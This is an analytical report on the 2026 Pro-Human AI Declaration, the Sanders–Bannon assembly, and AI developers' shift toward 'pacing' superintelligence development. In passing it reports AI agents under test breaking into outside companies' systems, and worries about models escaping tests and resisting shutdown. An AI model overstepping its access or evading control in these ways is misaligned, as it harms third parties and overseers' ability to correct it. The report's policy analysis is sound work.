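The October statement required its signatories to agree on only one sentence. In January 2026, FLI brought about 90 people to New Orleans to see whether a similar coalition could agree on much more. They approved the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI published on 4 March. In September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke from the same stage at an FLI event in Washington. The coalition's members agreed fairly easily on what they wanted from AI, but they agreed much less on how a government should bring it about.

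### The New Orleans meeting

Nguyen (2026) interviewed some of the attendees for *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, the most detailed account of the meeting. Guests did not know whom else the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had invited until they walked into the room at a Marriott hotel. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Nguyen places the meeting in early January, but FLI's event website, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), gives 26 to 28 January, which is more likely to be right.

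Tegmark recruited people personally. Joe Allen, the critic of transhumanism who used to report for Bannon's *War Room*, told Nguyen that Tegmark had also invited him to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, had talked with Tegmark for months. She could not come to New Orleans but helped draft the text.

The event's website lists about a hundred people, including a dozen FLI staff. Many of the others already worked on the dangers of AI at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety. David Krueger, who had proposed the one-sentence format of the 2023 extinction statement, was on the list, as was the head of Ekō, which had run its own petition for the October text. The list also included a rabbi, an official who oversees AI for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints,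 and a mother whose 15-year-old son had died after a "choking challenge" spread on social media.

The conservatives at the meeting included Allen and two Heritage Foundation staff members, but more of the guests came from liberal or progressive groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Demand Progress, the Roosevelt Institute and the Progressive Democrats of America. A conservative reading the list might reasonably doubt that the right was as well represented as the left.

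FLI invited nobody from the big AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen this was deliberate because corporate interests tend to dominate any meeting that includes them. The website lists Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety startup Conjecture, so FLI did not exclude everyone who runs an AI business. Still, its approach had changed a great deal since the 2017 Asilomar meeting, whose principles Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed.

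Richardson, director of communications at the G20 Interfaith Forum, described the discussions for the forum in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre opened by telling the guests that AI companies were racing to replace people, and that he wanted a declaration by the end of the meeting. The guests then discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power or erode human dignity, and how it would affect freedom and privacy. Those questions correspond to three of the declaration's five themes. They compared the big technology platforms to feudal manors and looked to unions and community groups as a counterweight. They also worried about despair and lost jobs, especially among young men.

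Neither Richardson nor Nguyen identifies a principle that anyone argued over. Nguyen writes that some political tensions remained, but Allen was surprised by how quickly people agreed. Of the 90 attendees, 94 percent approved even the least popular position, so only about five people did not.

That figure looks less remarkable given how FLI prepared the meeting. FLI chose the guests, and much of the text probably existed before they arrived. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) says that the coalition wrote the declaration in several workshops and gathered in New Orleans to ratify it. People who objected strongly to the project could also have declined to come.

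Javorsky kept hearing guests say that they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they got AI wrong. Stix and Maas had recommended much the same approach.

### Thirty-three principles

The published text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, and Hardin also gives that number. Dawn counted 34 at the launch, possibly because the version on the New Orleans website repeats the demand that companies describe their systems honestly.

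The principles come under five themes: human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, the protection of human experience, personal freedom, and the responsibility of AI companies. The signatories want an off-switch for powerful systems, and people with enough understanding and authority to overrule them. They also oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts. Much of the rest is about products people already use.

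The declaration calls for AI companies to test chatbots "like drugs" before release, to see whether they increase suicidal thinking or worsen mental illness. Tegmark had used the same comparison when he argued with Ball about superintelligence. Companies would also have to label AI-generated content that people could reasonably mistake for human work, and chatbots would have to identify themselves as artificial. An AI system that does the work of a doctor, lawyer or therapist would have to meet the duties of that profession. The declaration also covers manipulative chatbots for children, which Gordon-Levitt had complained about in October.

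The signatories also oppose legal personhood for AI and say developers should not design systems that would deserve it. The second part suits a mixed coalition because a Christian who believes that only humans can be persons can accept it, and so can a philosopher who thinks a machine might one day have moral claims and wants nobody to build one. Refusing personhood also has a practical purpose, since a company could otherwise try to blame its machine for harm. Another principle prohibits companies from using AI to avoid liability.

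The harshest penalty is criminal charges for executives, who would face them if they were responsible for a prohibited product aimed at children or for a system that caused catastrophic harm. Dawn summarised this as liability for products that cause "serious harm", a broader standard that would expose many more people to prosecution. The coalition did not specify which children's products should be illegal or whether an executive must have known of the danger, and a criminal law would have to define both.

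### The clause on superintelligence

The October demand reappears as the third principle, "No Superintelligence Race". Development should be "prohibited until" there is both "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The two conditions are the same as in October, but FLI changed the words around them. Scientists now have to agree only that development "can be done" safely, not that it "will be". FLI also replaced "not lifted before" with "until", which suggests that the prohibition ends as soon as both conditions hold. The old wording allowed it to continue after that, so someone like Fry, who would never lift it, has slightly less reason to like the new version. FLI may have meant nothing by these changes, since the clause reads like a quick paraphrase.

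The declaration also lacks a definition of superintelligence. FLI had put one in the October preamble but left it out of the new one.

Other principles make up for the weaker wording, and the full set is probably stricter than the October sentence. One principle forbids designs that let an AI system copy itself, improve itself without people or resist being shut down, and it has no conditions for lifting the ban. If superintelligence comes from machines that redesign themselves, as Tegmark expects, this principle would block it even after scientists and the public had approved. Another requires independent review of highly autonomous systems before they are developed, unless people could obviously control them. This review would come earlier than the check in Tegmark's licensing model.

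The commitment, however, is looser. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* says that signatories agree with "the spirit of" the principles. Rice, who committed to a prohibition in October, endorsed only the general direction of 33 principles in March and may have doubts about several of them.

The new preamble lists risks to social stability, national security, prosperity, civil liberties, privacy and democracy, and then to childhood, family, faith and community, but does not mention extinction. In it, FLI also warned of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, which is Allen's main subject. FLI had evidently decided that a union or a parents' group would join more readily over concerns about children and jobs than about extinction.

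### Who signed both texts

Most of the Americans who had made the October list politically surprising signed again. The table compares the prominent October signatories with the people whom Hardin, Nguyen, Dawn or the declaration's website named as supporters. Some people in the middle column may have signed the declaration without being mentioned.

| Group | Named for both texts | Named only for the October statement | Named only for the declaration |
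|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientists and technology critics | Bengio, Russell, Harris | Hinton, Yao | Meredith Whittaker |
| Populist right | Bannon, Beck | | |
| Politicians and officials | Rice | Mullen, Crowley, Robinson | Ralph Nader |
| Religious leaders | Moore, Kim | Benanti | |
| Business and philanthropy | Branson | Wozniak | Mustafa Suleyman, Mike Kubzansky |
| Trade unions | | | Weingarten |
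| Artists, writers and the Sussexes | | Fry, Harari, Gordon-Levitt, Prince Harry, Meghan | |

The names in the middle column are mostly scientists, celebrities and people from outside the United States. The declaration is a programme for American politics, so they may have been less useful to FLI this time. Some may also have been unwilling to endorse 33 principles. Hinton's absence from the launch publicity is hard to interpret because he had signed three earlier appeals. Gordon-Levitt has continued to work with the coalition.

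Nader, a consumer advocate and former presidential candidate, and Weingarten gave the coalition the well-known figures from the American left and the labour movement that the October list mostly lacked. Whittaker runs the foundation behind the messaging service Signal.

Suleyman's is the most surprising name, because he leads AI work at Microsoft. FLI quoted him on the October statement's website, although he did not sign that statement. The declaration's website now lists him beside Bengio, Bannon and Rice, but Hardin did not mention him in March, so he may have signed later. He would have found it much harder to sign a text that only prohibited superintelligence.

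The bigger change is that organisations could sign. The unions include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. FLI first told Nguyen that the AFL-CIO itself, the largest American federation of unions, had signed, then corrected this to the institute, a separate body. The religious organisations include Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, though neither is a church. The family groups include the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Parents RISE!, whose director was on the New Orleans list. On the left, Public Citizen and the Progressive Democrats of America also signed.

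Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could put only so much pressure on lawmakers by itself, but that they would be nervous if it came with other unions, religious organisations and allies from the other party. Lorenz's research on Congress supports this. According to the declaration's website, 908 individuals and 313 organisations have now endorsed it. These totals cannot be compared with October's, since FLI invites only organisations and prominent people to endorse the declaration.

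### What the coalition left out

The declaration is much more specific about some subjects than others. A lawmaker could turn the principles on labels, chatbot testing and liability into a bill without much further negotiation. On "shared prosperity", the declaration says only that people should share broadly in AI's benefits. A socialist could read that as a call for higher taxes and a guaranteed income, and a conservative as a call for well-paid jobs. The coalition left out taxes, welfare payments and public ownership, so its members did not have to choose between these readings.

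The coalition did not mention China, a treaty or trade, including exports of AI chips, although a prohibition on superintelligence would be hard to maintain without a policy on other countries.

The signatories want AI not to curtail free expression or religious practice. They do not mention false information, hate speech or political bias in chatbots, subjects on which the American left and right have fought for years. Allen told Nguyen that people see Musk's Grok as the "based" AI (roughly, proudly right-wing) and Anthropic's as the "woke" one. He found the distinction meaningless, though others in the coalition might disagree.

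The coalition also did not say whether Congress or the states should write the laws, even though the 2025 fight over state laws had first brought many of these groups together. It also went less far on weapons than its members might have. Allen said the New Orleans guests quickly agreed that AI should not have sole control of lethal weapons. The published text makes a general demand for human control, but the only weapons it mentions are weapons of mass destruction.

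FLI has not explained these gaps, and some may have practical causes, such as a wish to keep the text short. The clearest sign that members wanted more is a supplement that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute published the same day, which now appears below the declaration. The institute supported "the spirit" of the principles but asked for stronger labour rights, more collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. It also rejected the idea that people must accept AI as inevitable. Many conservatives would have refused to sign a text that included the section on collective bargaining. The supplement allowed a union to add its own demands and stay in the coalition, but it also shows how little the common text offers on the subject the union cares about most.

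The declaration partly avoids the vagueness that Stix and Maas had warned about. The coalition's members reached usable agreement on children, labels and company liability, but they found only wording that everyone could accept on the distribution of wealth.

### The advertising campaign and Humans First

FLI launched an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", at about the same time as the declaration. It planned to spend up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. According to Dawn, FLI said people in these states were already feeling AI's economic impact. All five states also had a Senate election in November 2026, but FLI, as a charity, may not campaign for candidates.

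The Future of Life Institute also tested the principles on voters. Its *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters in February to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Eighty percent preferred humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10 percent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Sixty-nine percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Few people would choose the less attractive statement in such pairs, so the results are weak evidence that voters would support a particular law.

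Allen doubted that advertising could create a movement. He told Nguyen that nobody could "engineer" one and that a text like the declaration could only inspire it. Allen was then a senior fellow at Humans First, a new group that tried to organise people from both sides. The group's history suggests how hard it is to organise them together.

In March, Humans First held a public meeting in a New York church. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that dozens of people came and that the organisers included Jeremy Ornstein, who had made his name in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. He and Allen were both on the New Orleans list. Spitfire News noticed that the organisers mostly avoided divisive subjects such as age checks for chatbots, although the group's Trump supporters were prominent online. During the meeting, Sacks attacked Humans First on X as "a censorship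 power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

Exactly a month after the meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" who wanted an America First AI policy. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, would lead it. Sacks's attack may have influenced the decision, but there is no proof. The change affected one small group and did not end FLI's coalition. But an organisation is harder to keep cross-party than a petition, because it needs a leader and leaders usually have a party.

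### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

FLI organised the Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom on 15 September 2026. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people attended. Gordon-Levitt was there, along with the actor Ashley Judd, clergy from several denominations, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Acemoğlu, who had signed the October statement, also came. Days earlier, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for AI development to slow down, so the press was paying more attention to the subject than in March.

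Sanders spoke first. He said the public had had virtually no say in the AI revolution and that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He worried that AI would surpass human intelligence and escape control, and argued that companies should not be allowed to keep improving systems if their own leaders admitted to losing control of them. He called regulating AI "as American as apple pie", neither progressive nor conservative. He also told the AI companies' chief executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who wanted strict rules, and announced that he would introduce a bill the following week to ban superintelligence.

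Bannon spoke directly after him. He called AI the defining issue of the time and said technology leaders had money and power but not the public's trust. "We're not doomers," he told the audience, but he would not give the companies "carte blanche". As in 2025, he objected mainly to the people who control AI.

Sanders and Bannon both wanted tougher limits on AI and warned that the technology could end in catastrophe. They also agreed about the companies. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes Bannon saying, in language Sanders might also have used, that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

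Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. He would end chip sales and exchanges of knowledge, and send all Chinese nationals in American laboratories back to China.

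A government could combine these positions by restricting chips now and offering to relax the restrictions in return for a treaty. But neither man proposed this, and they seem to have different aims. Sanders wants both countries to stop, while Bannon's first concern is that China should not benefit from American work. If Washington cut off China before regulating American companies, those companies could continue towards superintelligence, which the October signatories wanted to prevent.

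They also disagreed about who should act. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law, while Bannon preferred an executive order or similar action by Trump because he thought legislation would be "enormously complicated" and slow. An executive order is faster, but a later president can cancel it as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's.

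Both routes looked blocked that week. The day before the assembly, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he supported guardrails but thought that companies should police their own safety and that a moratorium would let China win.

A conservative who had helped write one of Beck's books had expected this kind of disagreement. In *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, published in The Blaze, he wrote that he shared almost all of Sanders's fears, including lost jobs, threats to privacy and the power of Silicon Valley. He suspected that they would "quickly diverge on the solutions", because he was reluctant to support any new regulation. But he added that neither the market nor Congress could responsibly ignore AI, so his position was not settled.

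### October to December 2026

By early December 2026, there seem to have been no reports of another joint campaign by Sanders and Bannon, or of an open break between them. The clearest change was that the subject was becoming more partisan. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and on 2 December Sanders announced a Senate speech to demand a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

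The conservative commentary *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (Townhall, 2026) treated this as a Democratic attack on technology that only Trump's veto could stop. It did not mention that Bannon and Beck had also called for a prohibition. Townhall was never part of FLI's coalition, so its hostility does not mean the coalition has split. But if many conservatives come to see a ban as a left-wing project, Bannon and Beck will find it harder to support one.

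The coalition's breadth will also be useful in the new Congress in a way it was not in October 2025. Lorenz found that diverse support helps more under divided government, which returns in January 2027. Democrats could then pass a ban in the House without Republican votes, but they would need many Republicans in both chambers to override a veto.

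## How AI developers answered, October 2025 to autumn 2026

No chief executive of a leading American AI developer signed the statement, although Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Tegmark had written to them expecting a refusal. According to Castanet, Tegmark sympathised with them because they were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and felt they had to keep going so nobody overtook them.

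That explains why no company stops by itself, but it explains the missing signatures less well, because FLI's prohibition would bind every developer at once and signatories did not have to stop first. An executive who privately wanted to stop but feared that rivals would pull ahead had good reason to sign. The simpler explanation is that most of these executives wanted to build superintelligence, and what several of them published over the following year supports this. By the summer of 2026, though, some of them also wanted governments to be able to slow the work down.

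### Employees who signed

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), a count made in November, lists six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI as signatories, none of them in the corporate leadership. The institute found no signatories at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Its October newsletter had mentioned Meta researchers, but may have included former employees. The count also confirms that one signatory, Peng Zhang, is the chief executive of Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer.

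FLI did not name the fifteen employees in this count. Particle News' *Hundreds sign cross-spectrum call to prohibit superintelligent AI development* names one current employee, Leo Gao of OpenAI. The true number could be higher if some signatories did not mention their employer, but it was probably still a very small share of the staff.

### The subpoenas

Before FLI released the statement, OpenAI had already subpoenaed several nonprofits critical of it, including FLI, for documents in its lawsuit with Musk. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported at least seven subpoenaed organisations on 15 October, a week before the release, so the subpoenas were not a response to the statement.

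Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that had helped draft SB 53, California's AI safety law, wrote that a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door one Tuesday night as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, quotes his account and describes what OpenAI wanted, including documents about any part Musk had played in founding Encode and any messages between Musk, Encode and Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes him saying that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

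Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. He said Encode had inserted itself into the case by filing a brief, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation", according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Ray Seilie, a litigator quoted in the same article, thought OpenAI could have demanded more.

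Kwon's explanation is more convincing for FLI than for Encode, because Musk had paid for FLI's first research grants and signed its 2023 letter. But OpenAI could have had a legitimate question about a rival's money and also welcomed the trouble it caused its critics by asking. Neither side has proved what OpenAI intended.

### Microsoft and OpenAI, 6 November 2025

Fifteen days after FLI released the statement, Microsoft and OpenAI each published a text about superintelligence. Neither company mentioned the statement, and there is no evidence that either was answering it. Albergotti (2025) made the connection himself in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, noting that hundreds of prominent people had just called for a ban.

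Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman after renegotiating its contract with OpenAI. The old contract had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and limited the size of the models it could train, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) promised AI that would always serve people. He mostly meant specialised systems with limited autonomy, and his main example was medical diagnosis. He wrote that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 85 percent of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while doctors reached about 20 percent at best. In FLI's terms such a system is a tool, which the prohibition would not cover.

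Suleyman wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee the safety of the more general kind of superintelligence. He added that people would have to keep it contained forever, because it would keep improving. Taken by itself, this is a good argument for the statement's condition about scientists.

In interviews that week, however, he supported acceleration. He told Axios (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025) that future gains would come from recursive self-improvement, with AI systems helping to build better ones, and that Microsoft was pursuing it. "We are accelerationists," he said. He told Goldman and Kahn that Sacks was right to want acceleration, within the limits of safety. But he also told Albergotti that accelerating whatever the consequences would be a "crazy suicide mission", and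 that developers would have to give up some capability to keep people in control.

Self-improvement is hard to combine with his promise of specialised systems, because a system that keeps improving may not stay within its specialty. It is also hard to reconcile with the Pro-Human Declaration, which he later endorsed and which rules out AI that improves itself without people. He could hold both positions if Microsoft's engineers controlled every step, but that control would depend largely on how closely they could check the AI's work.

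OpenAI came closer to FLI's wording. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and wrote that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them.

OpenAI's rule resembles the statement's safety condition, but it applies to deployment rather than development. Like Tegmark's licensing model, it would let a company build a superintelligence before showing that the company could control it. The rule doesn't require outside scientists to agree that the company has shown this, and it gives the public no say.

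OpenAI raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, and thought that safety research could help the world decide whether to do so. But it wanted minimal extra regulation for AI with roughly the capabilities of late 2025 systems. It doubted that ordinary regulation could do much about superintelligence, and preferred to work closely with the executive branches of several governments on that.

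### Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence"

Mark Zuckerberg gave the plainest argument for building superintelligence. In a Wall Street Journal article of 28 July 2026, he wrote that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, not whether it would exist. He wanted everyone to have it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), and he argued that safety rests on a balance of power. He reasoned that if many people have powerful AI, they can defend themselves against others who have it, much as programmers find and fix flaws in open-source software. He made an exception for biological threats, on which he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate.

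He developed the argument in a 6,500-word essay on 10 August. The same day, Meta released an open-weights model, which anyone can download, run and modify. He also gave Meta's independent board the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases and to check whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta presumably helped to write those criteria, and the board would check each model only after it had been built.

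Many of the statement's signatories share Zuckerberg's fear. Bannon also objects to a few people controlling AI, and most respondents in FLI's poll thought concentrated power was a good reason not to build superhuman AI. But Zuckerberg's remedy would make a prohibition almost impossible to enforce, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. His argument also works only if the owners of these systems can control them. If they cannot, giving everyone a superintelligence would multiply the danger.

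Aguirre made that objection on FLI's behalf. He asked what made Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. He then called on governments to help bring about a pause in advanced AI development. Such a pause could cover much more than superintelligence, and in October 2025 FLI had insisted that it did not want to slow AI development. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about the value of open AI but thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

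### "Pacing the Frontier"

Also on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into outside companies' systems, more than 1,200 employees of AI developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier".

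The signatories wanted governments to prepare technical and legal tools for a slowdown, such as ways of checking that everyone has slowed down, in case they need them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

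Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed the petition, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Meta had just published an argument for giving superintelligence to everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the petition as companies. thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

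The table compares FLI's November 2025 count with one Andrew Trask made on the evening the petition appeared. The percentages are rough because he took the companies' staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signed the statement | Signed "Pacing the Frontier" | Share of staff who signed the petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind (2026: all of Google) | 5 | 199 | 1.9% |

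About seventy times as many employees of these companies signed the petition as had signed the statement. Some of that difference must come from nine months of rapid progress and from the break-ins. Employees were also taking less of a risk, since Amodei had signed and OpenAI had helped with the wording. The petition's demands are also much weaker, so people who want to build superintelligence can sign it, and at least some of them did.

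thezvi explains how the wording attracted so many people. The drafters separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, chose the word "pacing" over "pause", and did not spell out the threat of extinction. FLI had also left its signatories' reasons open, and the petition's signatories disagree in much the same way. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wanted governments to be ready for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy promised to fight to make sure that "we don't pause forever".

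Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, disliked the vagueness of "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would take the phrase to mean models that sometimes escape from tests, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the drafters were right to make it so.

Dean Ball, who had called FLI's statement counterproductive and now worked for OpenAI, signed the petition. He wrote that he did not know whether anyone would need to slow AI down, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so. His main objection in 2025 had been to waiting for proof of safety, which the petition does not ask for. He may still distrust a global arrangement, but he was now asking for the tools that such an arrangement would use.

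The break-ins only partly explain the petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause, after finding that its Claude models wrote most of its code. On 14 July, a week before OpenAI's disclosure, Hassabis had proposed a body to test advanced models before release. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, the industry would fund the body, the federal government would oversee it, and its voluntary reviews could become binding.

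Altman's position seems to have changed more. After the break-ins he told reporters he had talked to White House officials about the need for pacing. Axios reports that he wanted governments, rather than any single company, to hold the tools and make the decisions. OpenAI also paused some of its own training. That pause is some evidence against the claim that no company can stop alone, though a company can recover much more easily from a short, partial pause than from one that lasts years.

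### September 2026

Early in September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes all three men.

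Hubinger's admission matters for the statement because he runs the work that is supposed to make superintelligence safe. If he does not think there is a plan, scientists are far from the consensus that FLI requires.

On 9 September OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open*, in which its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening yet and that OpenAI should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI had also become more cautious about its own plans. In October 2025 it had set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In a later post, Altman and Pachocki instead described people and machines working together and called for an international body that could slow development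 if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's walking tree Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. If governments cannot move much faster, the obvious alternative is to slow AI down. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match this commitment and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

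Any of these policies would require governments to know what a company is building before the public sees it, and evaluators inside the company could tell them. But evaluators can only report a danger. Someone else must be able to stop the work, and Amodei's first step gives no one that power.

### Prohibition, pause and pacing

The executives who endorsed pacing did not endorse FLI's prohibition or ask for a pause like the one FLI proposed in 2023.

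| | Prohibition (FLI's statement, 2025) | Pause (FLI's letter, 2023) | Pacing (the employees' petition, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Development of superintelligence | Training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing yet; advanced AI research may slow down later |
| Who decides | Not specified, though scientists and the public must both agree before it ends | The laboratories, or governments if the laboratories do not act quickly | Not specified; the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort |
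| What ends it | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | At least six months must pass | Not specified |

The developers moved furthest toward FLI's position on who should decide. In 2025 nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for applying its rule on deployment. By September 2026 the company wanted mandatory rules, and Altman wanted governments to control the pace. But neither he nor Amodei accepted the statement's second condition, strong public buy-in. Altman favours democratic processes, but an elected government can approve something that most voters dislike.

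The developers changed their positions less on what should stop. Lehane's sentence is the closest OpenAI has come to the statement, and its phrase "unless and until it can be done safely" is close to FLI's own wording. In November 2025 OpenAI had set a condition only on deploying superintelligence, but here it set one on a method of developing it.

But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met this condition, and the promise required little immediate change, since Lehane wrote that nobody was yet doing what it ruled out. Amodei wrote the same week that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The two probably agree on the facts, because Lehane's promise covers only fully autonomous self-improvement. OpenAI still aims to build automated researchers that work under human supervision. If supervised machines do nearly all the research and people approve work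 they barely understand, a company could get very close to superintelligence without breaking the promise.

AI developers hardly changed their position on what would end the restraint. Neither the petition nor Lehane's article sets a public test that developers must pass before they speed up again, although Lehane wants governments to agree on safety standards for slowing and stopping.

Pacing could be strict or loose depending on how governments design it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that outside assessors estimate how much risk each company creates and that the government enforce a maximum, for example 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11 percent, which few supporters of a prohibition would accept. But a government could set the limit far lower. If the limit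 were close to zero and the assessors shared Tegmark's opinion of the danger, pacing would in practice prohibit superintelligence.

### Whether pacing removes the danger

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in September, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk*, that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction, and that only a worldwide prohibition would address it. He also thought pacing was too broad, because it would slow all AI, including systems that countries need for defence and their economies. ControlAI has given congressional offices a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI development alone.

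Slowing down would have some benefit, since researchers can use the extra time. One commentator whom thezvi quotes used to think that slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knew. He thought that six more months might decide the outcome. A slower pace also gives governments more time to write laws, including the one Miotti wants.

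Miotti is right, though, that pacing alone has no stopping point. If developers slow down for five years and still do not know how to control a superintelligence, FLI's text would forbid them to continue. The petition's signatories have not said what should happen in that case. Extra time helps only if researchers use it to solve the problem or governments use it to prepare a ban.

Miotti is less convincing when he treats pacing and prohibition as rivals. To enforce a prohibition, governments would have to know who is training large models and be able to check that other countries are keeping the agreement. They would need much the same tools to pace development, and Carroll signed the petition partly because he thought those tools might one day help enforce a ban. Miotti worries that legislators who have voted for pacing may feel that they have dealt with superintelligence and lose interest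 in prohibiting it.

### Whether the companies mean it

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, doubted that the companies' lobbyists were asking for the same things as their executives. He wrote on X that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite". According to Axios, his example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

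Calvin had similarly alleged in 2025 that OpenAI tried to "gut" SB 53 by asking California's governor to exempt companies that worked with the federal government on evaluating AI. Kwon rejected Calvin's allegations.

Ball replied for OpenAI that the company was working on safeguards no government yet required, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. He admitted that OpenAI did not have such a policy yet and said that other companies lacked one too. His reply did not address Bores's complaint about audits.

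Lehane's article was a better answer. He wrote that OpenAI had supported SB 53, similar laws in New York and Illinois, and independent audits in the Massachusetts bill. He also endorsed four more California bills, including one on the standards and independence of AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had changed its position because of the recent jump in AI's capabilities.

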